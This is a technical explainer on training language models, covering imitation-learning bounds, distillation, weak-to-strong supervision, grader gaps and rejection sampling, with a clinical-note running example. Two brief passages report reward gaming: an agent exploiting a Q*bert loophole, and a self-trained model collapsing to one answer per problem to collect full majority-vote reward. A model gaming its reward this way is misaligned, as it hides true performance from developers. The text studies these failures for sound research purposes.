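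Suppose that a program chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured in situations that the expert reaches. Let $C$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

$$C(\text{imitator}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The program has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most $\varepsilon T^2$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that this bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the number of spoiled steps grows with the square of $T$.

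A common illustration uses an error rate of 1% per token. The probability of writing 100 tokens without a mistake is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. If every token from the first mistake onwards is wrong, a 100-token answer has about 37 wrong tokens on average, compared with 1 if mistakes didn't affect later tokens. The number of wrong tokens also grows faster than the answer's length, which is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1% per token, a 10-token answer has about 0.055 wrong tokens on average, and a 100-token answer has about 4.9, roughly 90 times as many.

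These figures assume that the model never recovers, which is too pessimistic for most writing. A note that begins with an awkward phrase can still report the right diagnosis. They also assume that the error rate per token stays the same however long the demonstrations are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this needn't be so when training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

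$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{imitator}) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the mean score as before, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $R$ is the largest possible total score. The length of the output doesn't appear in the formula. If a grader gives each finished note a single score between 0 and 1, $R$ is 1 whether the note has 50 tokens or 500.

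The proof bounds the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in an answer, while the older argument bounds the error at one step and then multiplies. If that probability is 10%, the error rate is about 0.1% per token for 100-token answers and 0.01% for 1,000-token answers. Longer demonstrations can lower the per-token rate because they contain more tokens and a language model uses the same parameters at every position. When the expert's choices vary, as a clinician's wording does, the guarantee weakens and the gap shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

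Their main guarantees require that the student be able to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when it can't, for example when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They use the squared Hellinger distance to compare the probabilities the two models give to whole answers. The distance is zero when the models agree. In some cases the best available student is very close to the teacher, but next-token training settles on another student whose distance is larger by a factor proportional to the answer's length. For a 300-token answer, the best student's distance could be 0.0001 and the trained student's something like 0.03.

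Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this in every case. Other methods can in theory, but they require too much computation. These are worst-case results. The DeepSeek students' reasoning traces often run to thousands of tokens, which shows that long answers don't always cause trouble. The risk is greatest when a small student copies a much larger teacher and a single early error can ruin the rest of the answer.

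### Facts the student doesn't know

A correct demonstration can still teach the student model a bad habit. Suppose a clinician writes "allergic to penicillin" in a note because it is in the patient's file, though nobody mentions it during the consultation. The student is given only the transcript, so it can't learn when to include the allergy. It learns instead that notes sometimes mention allergies that the transcript doesn't, and it may start inventing them.

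Something similar happens with general knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) collected 170 answers from Google's PaLM 2-S model to each of a set of factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

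The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance on separate questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and the unknown facts had seriously reduced its accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained on facts that the original sometimes got right barely changed, going from 43.6% to 43.2%.

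A linear formula predicted accuracy well across all the training runs. Accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each tenth of the training set made up of previously unknown facts that the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for each tenth made up of already known facts that it had learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews one possible mechanism, in which a model that has learned a new fact assigns higher probability to the names in that fact, even in unrelated contexts.

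One remedy is to edit the demonstrations so that they contain only what the student already knows. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues did this in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) for 3,468 conversation prompts with human-written responses. They split each response into individual claims, and a helper model wrote five questions about each claim that depended on knowledge. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each question twice. A claim stayed if the base model recalled it in answer to at least two questions and contradicted it in answer to no more than two. Otherwise the helper removed it. If too little of a response was left, the helper replaced the response with a refusal to answer.

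They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 36.0% of the model's claims after ordinary SFT and 56.2% after SFT on the edited responses. By these percentages, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. But the model trained on the edited responses also refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious way of answering, and found that almost all the refusals were about people or things on which ordinary SFT led to false claims.

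A gentler method, which removes a claim from the training data when the base model gives it a low probability, kept nearly all of the supported claims. The resulting model made 5,043 supported claims, 45.1% of its total. Training on the base model's own responses without checking them didn't help, and 34.0% of that model's claims were supported. A developer may prefer the gentler method for complete notes, or accept the other method's refusals to limit invented facts. Neither method adds knowledge to the model, so if good notes depend on information in the patient's file, the file needs to be in the prompt.

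### On-policy distillation

If the student makes mistakes that its teacher would never make, the teacher can show it how to continue from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this method, called DAgger, for control tasks. The learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections together with all the earlier data. They prove that the excess loss then grows like $uT\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the length of the task, $\varepsilon$ is now measured in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the excess loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

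For language models the equivalent is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes a whole answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

This loss is the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged. It penalises the student for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability, whereas SFT penalises the student for assigning too little probability to the teacher's outputs.

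The teacher's probabilities also carry information that a single demonstration lacks. In the earlier examples about an allergy and a headache, the student gave the demonstrated word a probability of 0.8, so SFT assigned both a loss of 0.22. If the teacher gives "allergic" 0.99 and "not" 0.01 in the allergy example, but divides its probability between "reports" and "describes" exactly as the student does in the headache example, the average loss is 0.43 for the allergy and zero for the headache. Training then concentrates on the dangerous error.

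On-policy distillation has worked well in practice. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already undergone ordinary distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. The theoretical results are less encouraging. Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the expert during training brings no guaranteed advantage if the student can reproduce the expert and shares its parameters across positions. The barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues found for students that can't reproduce the expert also applies to methods of this kind.

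On-policy distillation still needs a good teacher whose token probabilities the developer can see, which rules out many commercial models. The teacher must also predict good continuations of whatever the student writes, and its predictions may be poor when the student's note is muddled. The loss reaches zero when the student's token probabilities match the teacher's, so if the teacher's notes average 0.8, the student's will still average about 0.8.

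### Supervisors weaker than the student

Sometimes the only available supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting small language models supervise large ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with mistakes. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels. To find out what the large model could do with perfect supervision, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on the correct labels. They reported the share of the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

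$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. Computing the PGR requires correct labels, so a developer who lacks them has to guess which published result the task resembles.

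The results varied widely between tasks. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. This rose to nearly 80% with an extra loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident predictions when they disagreed with the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. For reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

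A student can outperform its supervisor here because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. As with human demonstrators, the student can average out random errors but tends to learn consistent ones. Suppose a supervisor marks notes correctly except that it passes every note that leaves out an allergy, and such notes make up 20% of the total. The student can learn that rule from the text, and if it does, it will be right only 80% of the time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues saw signs of this in some settings, where the student's true accuracy rose at first and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely, sometimes before it had finished a single pass through the data.

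These experiments used labels rather than demonstrations. If a weak model writes the clinical notes and the student imitates them, the student's notes are about as good as the weak model's. If the weak model instead grades notes and the student learns from those grades, the student can become a more accurate judge than the weak model, and the developer can use it as a grader. The 10% figure for reward models suggests the gain would be modest, since judging clinical notes is more like judging chatbot answers than like the standard language tasks.

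## Why judging an answer can be easier than producing one

A weak model's grades can help a stronger model only if they separate the stronger model's good answers from its bad ones. The same is true of any grader. The *generation-verification gap* is the improvement a grader can bring by choosing among a model's answers. To measure it, a developer samples $n$ answers to each prompt, lets the grader choose one, and compares the chosen answers with single samples:

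$$\text{gap}_n = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{j^*})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_1)\big], \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le n} v(x, y_j).$$

Here $v$ is the grader's score, $r$ is the answer's true quality, and $y_{j^*}$ is the answer the grader scores highest. If each answer is either right or wrong, the gap is the accuracy of the chosen answers minus the accuracy of a single sample.

In the running example, the base model writes the best note 5% of the time, but a batch of ten notes has a 40% chance of containing at least one. If a perfect grader picks the best of each batch, the chosen notes average 0.69. Single notes average 0.175, so the gap is about 0.51. If the grader picks at random, the gap is zero.

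Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, mostly use a version in which the grader keeps every answer that passes a threshold. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's answers to one prompt are right, and that the grader accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers, minus the original accuracy, is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

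If a model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, 66% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 36 points. There is no gain if the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, or if the model's answers to the prompt are all right or all wrong, however good the grader is. Average accuracy over many prompts can hide this. Selection helps a model that gets every question right on half its attempts, but not one that always gets the same half of the questions right, though both have 50% accuracy.

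### Tasks where checking is easier, and models that can't check

Anyone can check a completed sudoku by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, but solving one may take a long search. Similarly, unit tests can check a date-sorting function without containing a sorting method.

Other answers are about as hard to check as to produce. Someone who doesn't know when a village church was built usually can't tell whether 1612 is the right year. To find a subtle flaw in a long proof, a reader has to follow every step and notice the one that doesn't hold, which may take as much skill as writing a correct proof. In a clinical note, a grader can easily compare the allergies with those in the transcript, but needs roughly a doctor's knowledge to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

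A model may be unable to check an answer even when the check is easy in principle. Song and colleagues tested this by having models grade their own answers, 128 per question. The table shows their results for Qwen-2 models on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. For the factual questions, it shows the result from the better of two thresholds.

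| Model size (parameters) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62% | 0.04 | 13.87% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 2.09% | −0.07 | 29.09% | 0.79 |
| 72 billion | 8.82% | 16.99 | 41.45% | 0.28 |

Selection nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but didn't help the smaller models, which couldn't reliably check a filled-in grid even when told how. Song and colleagues suspect the models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku. The gap was close to zero for factual questions at every model size.

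On school and competition mathematics, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a score, but the smallest models mostly did not. When Song and colleagues let one model grade another's answers, larger graders increased the gap and more capable generators reduced it, because a better model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Combining three ways of asking for a judgment also helped. With the 72-billion-parameter model, each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points alone, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.65. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may check sudoku easily, but a developer still has to measure the gap for the particular model, grader and task.

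In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a much larger gap for facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, each worded ten ways, and tested the models after every pass through the data. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, though in one of the smaller models it never did. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the invented ones much faster than the ability to recognise them.

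Davidson and colleagues saw the same pattern in commercial models. GPT 5.4 at a low reasoning setting was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If those rates applied to every game and to the model's own guesses, the formula above would give a gap of 37 points.

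That is probably far too optimistic. GPT 5.4 may know some games well and others not at all, which would leave little to select from. It may also be more likely to accept a wrong score if it produced the score itself. Davidson and colleagues supplied the scores for the model to judge, whereas Song and colleagues tested selection among a model's own answers, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

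### Model-written checkers compared with model-written answers

A developer without ideal answers could ask a strong model to write a program that checks answers, rather than the answers themselves. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on logic and algorithm puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that generate puzzles and check solutions, and 418 of these passed the researchers' quality filters. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL, using rewards from three sources. Claude's checkers could score each answer directly, or the reward could depend on matching a reference answer, which either a program written by Claude computed or Claude worked out in words. The researchers tested the trained models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and on a harder successor (BBEH).

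| Source of the reward | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Answers worked out in words | 68.83 | 14.33 |
| Answers computed by code | 74.94 | 14.24 |
| Checkers | 75.24 | 14.61 |

He and colleagues present this as evidence that checkers make better supervision than answers. On BBH, checkers beat answers worked out in words by more than 6 points, but they beat answers computed by code by only 0.3 points, which is within measurement error. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from running code, which produces fewer errors than reasoning in words. On BBEH, the source of the reward made almost no difference.

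The comparison also mixes checking with solving, because the quality filters admitted a puzzle if its checker worked without a reference answer or if code could solve it efficiently. In the example He and colleagues print, the checker solves the puzzle itself by finding the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, then compares the results. Checkers should matter more where no program can compute the answer, as with the company that wants a faster routine.

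### Learning a grader from comparisons

For tasks such as summarisation, a developer can train a reward model on people's comparisons and then use RL to find a policy that scores well, as Stiennon and colleagues did. A simpler option is to train the policy directly on the comparisons, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method of this kind is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why the two-stage method usually works better, even though it has no advantage in theory.

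Information theory suggests that training through a reward model should, if anything, work worse than training directly on the comparisons. The reward model is trained entirely on the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. In the RL stage, it scores new answers that no person has compared, so its scores reflect only what it has already learned. Under the data processing inequality, each step can lose information about preferences but can't add any.

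Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods give the same policy under ideal conditions. The proof treats a policy as a grader that scores each answer by the logarithm of its probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$.

Training a policy directly on comparisons amounts to choosing, from all scoring functions of this form, the one that makes the observed preferences most likely. Suppose the two-stage method chooses its reward model from the same set of functions. It then minimises the same loss over the same set, so it finds the same function, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$. The RL stage looks for the policy with the highest average score plus entropy, where the entropy term rewards varied answers. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

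$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

The exponential undoes the logarithm, so RL produces the same policy as direct training. For example, if only two summaries are possible and people prefer one 75% of the time, a reward model learns a score difference of about 1.1. Both methods then produce a policy that writes the preferred summary 75% of the time. The proof assumes perfect optimisation. A second version covers the usual case in which training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, but it further assumes that the available policies include the ideal solutions.

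### The summarisation experiments of 2025

The experiments contradicted this prediction. Swamy and colleagues used open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and the Reddit posts and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had published. To keep the two methods as similar as possible, they started the policies and reward models from the same fine-tuned model, used the same comparisons to train them, and used DPO as the optimiser for both methods. In the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries.

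GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts. The two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the difference stayed about the same when the researchers used only part of the comparisons. A second stage also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same data, without new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the cause. Some earlier work blamed direct training for failing to keep the policy close to its starting point, but here both methods used the same penalty for moving away from it. Another possibility was that the extra samples make the optimisation easier even though they contain no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier. The researchers nearly tripled the number of posts in the second stage, and the win rate barely changed. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, they replaced the human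 comparisons with pairs written by a single model and labelled by GPT-4o. The second stage still improved the DPO policy.

The explanation with more support was that reward models judge unfamiliar answers better. An ordinary reward model predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than a policy's log-probabilities did, and it picked better summaries from large batches. But both started from the same network and learned from the same data, so these results did not explain why the reward model had learned more.

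Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good grader is a simpler function than a good policy. In their maze example, a learner can judge routes with one rule: a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall beats any route that doesn't. It can learn this rule from a few varied routes, but to walk the maze it must learn the right direction at every square. Similarly, a reward model scores a finished summary, so it can detect whether the main point is missing. A policy has to choose each word before the rest of the summary exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good all the possible continuations are.

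Neural networks tend to need less data to learn simpler functions. If the reward model is simpler than the policy, a limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. The RL stage then searches only the policies that are best according to some simple grader, whereas direct training has to search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would find the same policy if it could be limited to that smaller set, provided that the models can represent the solutions. They know of no practical way to limit it this way except by learning a reward model first.

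If they are right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where grading is no simpler than writing. They tested this with summaries of only two words, which need almost no planning, and the second stage raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference. An exact grader would have to know every reference summary, and a policy with that knowledge could copy them out. The second stage brought no improvement on this test, although another round of direct training brought a little. On ordinary summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy chose about as well as full-sized ones, which fits the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

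The evidence is still indirect. Nobody measured how complex the learned reward models and policies were, and two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement with any method. The explanation also predicts that the advantage will vanish with enough comparisons, which didn't happen with the data available. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to write summaries directly would require far more comparisons than they had. They don't claim to have completely ruled out the other explanations.

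The experiments cover only preference data, and Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to SFT by analogy. They cite similar findings by others and prove one related result. Some methods add the model's own answers to SFT as examples to avoid. In a simple version, the extra term averages to zero, so the average update is the same as in plain SFT. Training on a model's own unfiltered answers averages to zero for the same reason.

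The information argument applies only to a grader learned from existing data. A unit test that runs on a new program, or a clinician who marks a new note, adds information that no earlier dataset contained. The developer in the running example could therefore benefit both from the new information in each grade and from the simplicity of what the grader has to know.

### Rankings that lead beyond the demonstrators

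A reward model trained on imperfect work can also guide a model towards better work than any of the training examples. Suppose a robot has made three runs of 1, 2 and 3 metres, and someone ranks the longer runs higher. A model that imitated these runs perfectly would average 2 metres. A reward model trained on the ranking may learn to score longer runs higher, and RL can then look for a way to cover 10 metres.

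Researchers developed this idea for robots and video games before they applied it to language models. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) explain why rankings help in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Many reward functions are consistent with a set of demonstrations, including one that gives every action a score of zero. A ranking in which some runs are worse than others rules out that function, which scores all runs equally. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each randomly chosen comparison halves the range of possible weights on average, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of it. Real comparisons, however, are not random in the way this calculation requires.

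They also prove a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrators:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The left-hand side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy $\pi^*$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learner's behaviour differs from $\pi^*$'s, and $\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any step. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right-hand side. Mediocre demonstrators are therefore easier to beat than excellent ones, and small errors in the reward add up over a long task.

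Their method needs no human ranking. A program first learns to imitate the demonstrations. The researchers then make it choose random actions some of the time, and assume that more randomness means worse play. They rank the resulting runs by randomness, train a reward model on the ranking and use RL to maximise the learned reward. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 59, plain imitation averaged 30 and the new method averaged 95. The new method beat the best demonstration in eight of nine games and simulated robot tasks.

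These figures come from the best of three training runs, and one of the eight successes, in Q\*bert, exploited a known loophole in the game. In Pong the method did far worse than the demonstrations. A reward model trained on automatic rankings can learn only the differences that the noise creates. If the developer deleted random sentences from decent clinical notes, the model could learn that complete notes are better, but not that a diagnosis is wrong. Learning to detect wrong diagnoses would require rankings from someone who can recognise them.

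### When the gap is zero

When a grader's gap is zero, fine-tuning on the answers it keeps leaves the average score unchanged, apart from random drift, and RL has no useful signal either. The developer then needs information from outside the model, such as a clinician's judgment, a stronger grader or a program that can run the answer. If the grader is only missing a fact, giving it the patient's file may be enough. A better grader won't help if the model's answers to each prompt are all equally bad.

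A gap can also close during training. Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models themselves had marked as correct. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to produce at least one right answer in a large batch of attempts. The researchers suggest that the models had failed to recognise rare correct answers, so the training made them less likely to give those answers.

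Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, show a more extreme case. They had a mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and used RL to reward the answers that agreed with the most common one. On a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when the correct answers were used for the reward. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, because the model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. All 32 attempts then agreed, so every answer earned the full reward, and the majority answer was no better than a single sample.

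Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on it peaks. The developer of the clinical-note model has no known answers, but clinicians can score two notes for each of 200 transcripts, one picked by the grader and one at random, without knowing which is which. The average difference in scores estimates the gap with a standard error of at most about 0.07. Repeating the test between rounds of training would show when the grader has stopped helping.

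## Building training answers by filtering and repairing attempts

If a grader can pick out a model's better answers, developers can use it to build the missing SFT demonstrations. The model attempts each prompt, the grader scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. If too few pass, a person or another model can correct the failures and submit them to the grader again. The training step is ordinary SFT in both cases.

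### Filtering attempts

Researchers call the first approach *rejection sampling*. The procedure is short:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every answer with the grader.
3. Keep the answers that reach a chosen score and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answers that remain.
5. Repeat with the new model for as long as the results improve.

STaR, a 2022 method, applied this loop to reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, then trained on the attempts that reached the correct final answer.

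Training on all of a model's own answers changes nothing on average, as shown earlier, because the answers follow the distribution that the model already has. Accepted answers follow a different one. If the grader accepts answer $y$ with probability $a(x, y)$, they follow

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\, a(x, y')}.$$

This is the model's own distribution conditioned on passing. The denominator is the *pass rate*, the share of the model's answers to the prompt that the grader accepts. SFT moves the model towards $q$.

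In the running example, the base model writes notes that score 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. If the developer keeps notes that score at least 0.5, five-sixths of the training set scores 0.5 and one-sixth scores 1, for a mean of 0.58. A model that copied this set perfectly would raise its mean score from 0.175 to 0.58. Keeping only the notes that score 1 gives a perfect training set, but the model needs 20 attempts on average for each accepted note, compared with 3.3 at the lower threshold.

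Raising the threshold in stages can take fewer attempts. After a round at 0.5, a model that copies the kept notes perfectly writes a note that scores 1 one time in six, so a second round that keeps only those notes needs an average of six attempts for each. Collecting 1,000 notes in each round takes about 9,300 attempts in total, while collecting 1,000 notes that score 1 directly from the base model takes 20,000. A second round at 0.5 would not improve the model, because every note would already pass.

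There is also a general argument that a round of filtering shouldn't lower the pass rate. Write $P_\theta(x)$ for the pass rate on prompt $x$. For any distribution $q$ over answers,

$$\log P_\theta(x) \ge \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, a(x, y)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

and the two sides are equal when $q$ is the distribution of accepted answers. Filtering therefore makes the bound exact for the current model. SFT then raises the right-hand side, because $\pi_\theta$ is the only part of it that training changes, and the left-hand side must rise at least as much. Statisticians call this alternation expectation-maximisation, and ReST-EM, a method from 2023, takes its name from it. The argument assumes plenty of samples and successful optimisation, and it concerns only what the grader accepts, which may not be what the developer wants.

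Filtering can't add an answer the model never writes. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is zero, $q(y \mid x)$ is zero too, and a prompt contributes nothing to the training set if none of its attempts pass.

### A model that filters its own answers

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested whether a model can both write and grade solutions. They took mathematics, science and programming questions from a public dataset and threw away the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to reason, wrote eight solutions to each question and then checked them itself.

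The model checked each solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared that guess with the real question. It then searched the solution for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally judged whether the solution was complete and correct. Each check ran five times, and a single rejection was enough to discard the solution. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question.

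They also trained the model on unfiltered solutions for comparison. The tests below are two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), two sets of difficult, mainly scientific questions (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam), and two sets of programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Scores are the percentage correct on the first attempt.

| Test | Before training | After SFT on unfiltered solutions | After SFT on accepted solutions |
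|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

Training on unfiltered solutions made the model slightly worse at programming, unlike in the experiments by Zhang, Bai and colleagues. Lee and Liang also reshaped the distribution before sampling from it, using a temperature of 0.8 and a limit on unlikely tokens. A developer therefore has to test whether reshaping helps or hurts a particular model.

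The table probably overstates how much the filter contributed in mathematics. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is three problems. When each check ran once or three times instead of five, with everything else the same, the gain on AIME was 1.7 points. On the four other sets of mathematics problems that Lee and Liang used to decide when to stop training, the average gain was 5.0 points with filtering and 3.8 without. The evidence is clearer in programming, where the score on the set used to decide when to stop training rose by 5.8 points with filtering and fell by 1.9 without.

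The design of the grader also mattered. Replacing the three checks with a single prompt that asked whether the solution was correct, still run five times, reduced the average gain on the two competitions from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Strict checks also need enough solutions to choose from. With only one solution per question, raising the number of repetitions from three to five cut the average gain on the competitions from about 3.6 points to 1.5. Lee and Liang attribute such losses to a shortage of accepted solutions.

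This checking takes many calls to the model. The first check takes two calls and the others take one each, so five repetitions take 20 calls per solution. Writing and checking eight solutions therefore takes up to 168 calls per question, or up to 8.9 million calls for the 53,125 mathematics questions.

A developer could instead skip the training and filter the model's attempts each time someone uses it. Lee and Liang tried this too, and the untrained model scored 68.0 on AIME and 45.3 on HMMT, almost as high as the trained model. But it needed up to 168 calls per problem, while the trained model needed one. On these figures, the model has to be used about 53,000 times before training saves compute overall, or somewhat more counting the fine-tuning itself.

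The same recipe improved the average score in each subject for both a smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) and a larger one (8 billion). These results all come from a single round. Further rounds might add little, because Song and colleagues found that the gap between judging and producing answers almost disappeared after two or three rounds of a similar procedure.

### Easy prompts and lost variety

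Pass rates can differ greatly between prompts even when the average is 5%. Suppose that 10% of the transcripts describe routine consultations, for which 41% of the model's notes pass, and the rest describe difficult ones, for which 1% pass. The average is still 5%. If the model writes 20 notes for each transcript and the developer keeps every note that passes, 82% of the training set comes from the routine consultations, which the model already handles best.

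Limiting the number of notes per transcript reduces this bias.

| Rule | Share of the training set from routine consultations |
|---|---|
| Keep every accepted note | 82% |
| Keep at most two per transcript | 53% |
| Keep at most one per transcript | 38% |

Routine consultations are still overrepresented under the strictest rule, because 82% of the difficult transcripts have no accepted note. The developer can generate more attempts for the difficult transcripts. With 100 attempts each instead of 20, 63% would have at least one accepted note.

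Lee and Liang compared two of these rules. Keeping only the first accepted solution to each mathematics question improved the average competition score by 8.4 points, while keeping every accepted solution improved it by 4.9, despite the larger training set. They suggest that the difference may come from the extra weight on easy questions, repetition among the additional solutions, or poor solutions that passed the checks. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

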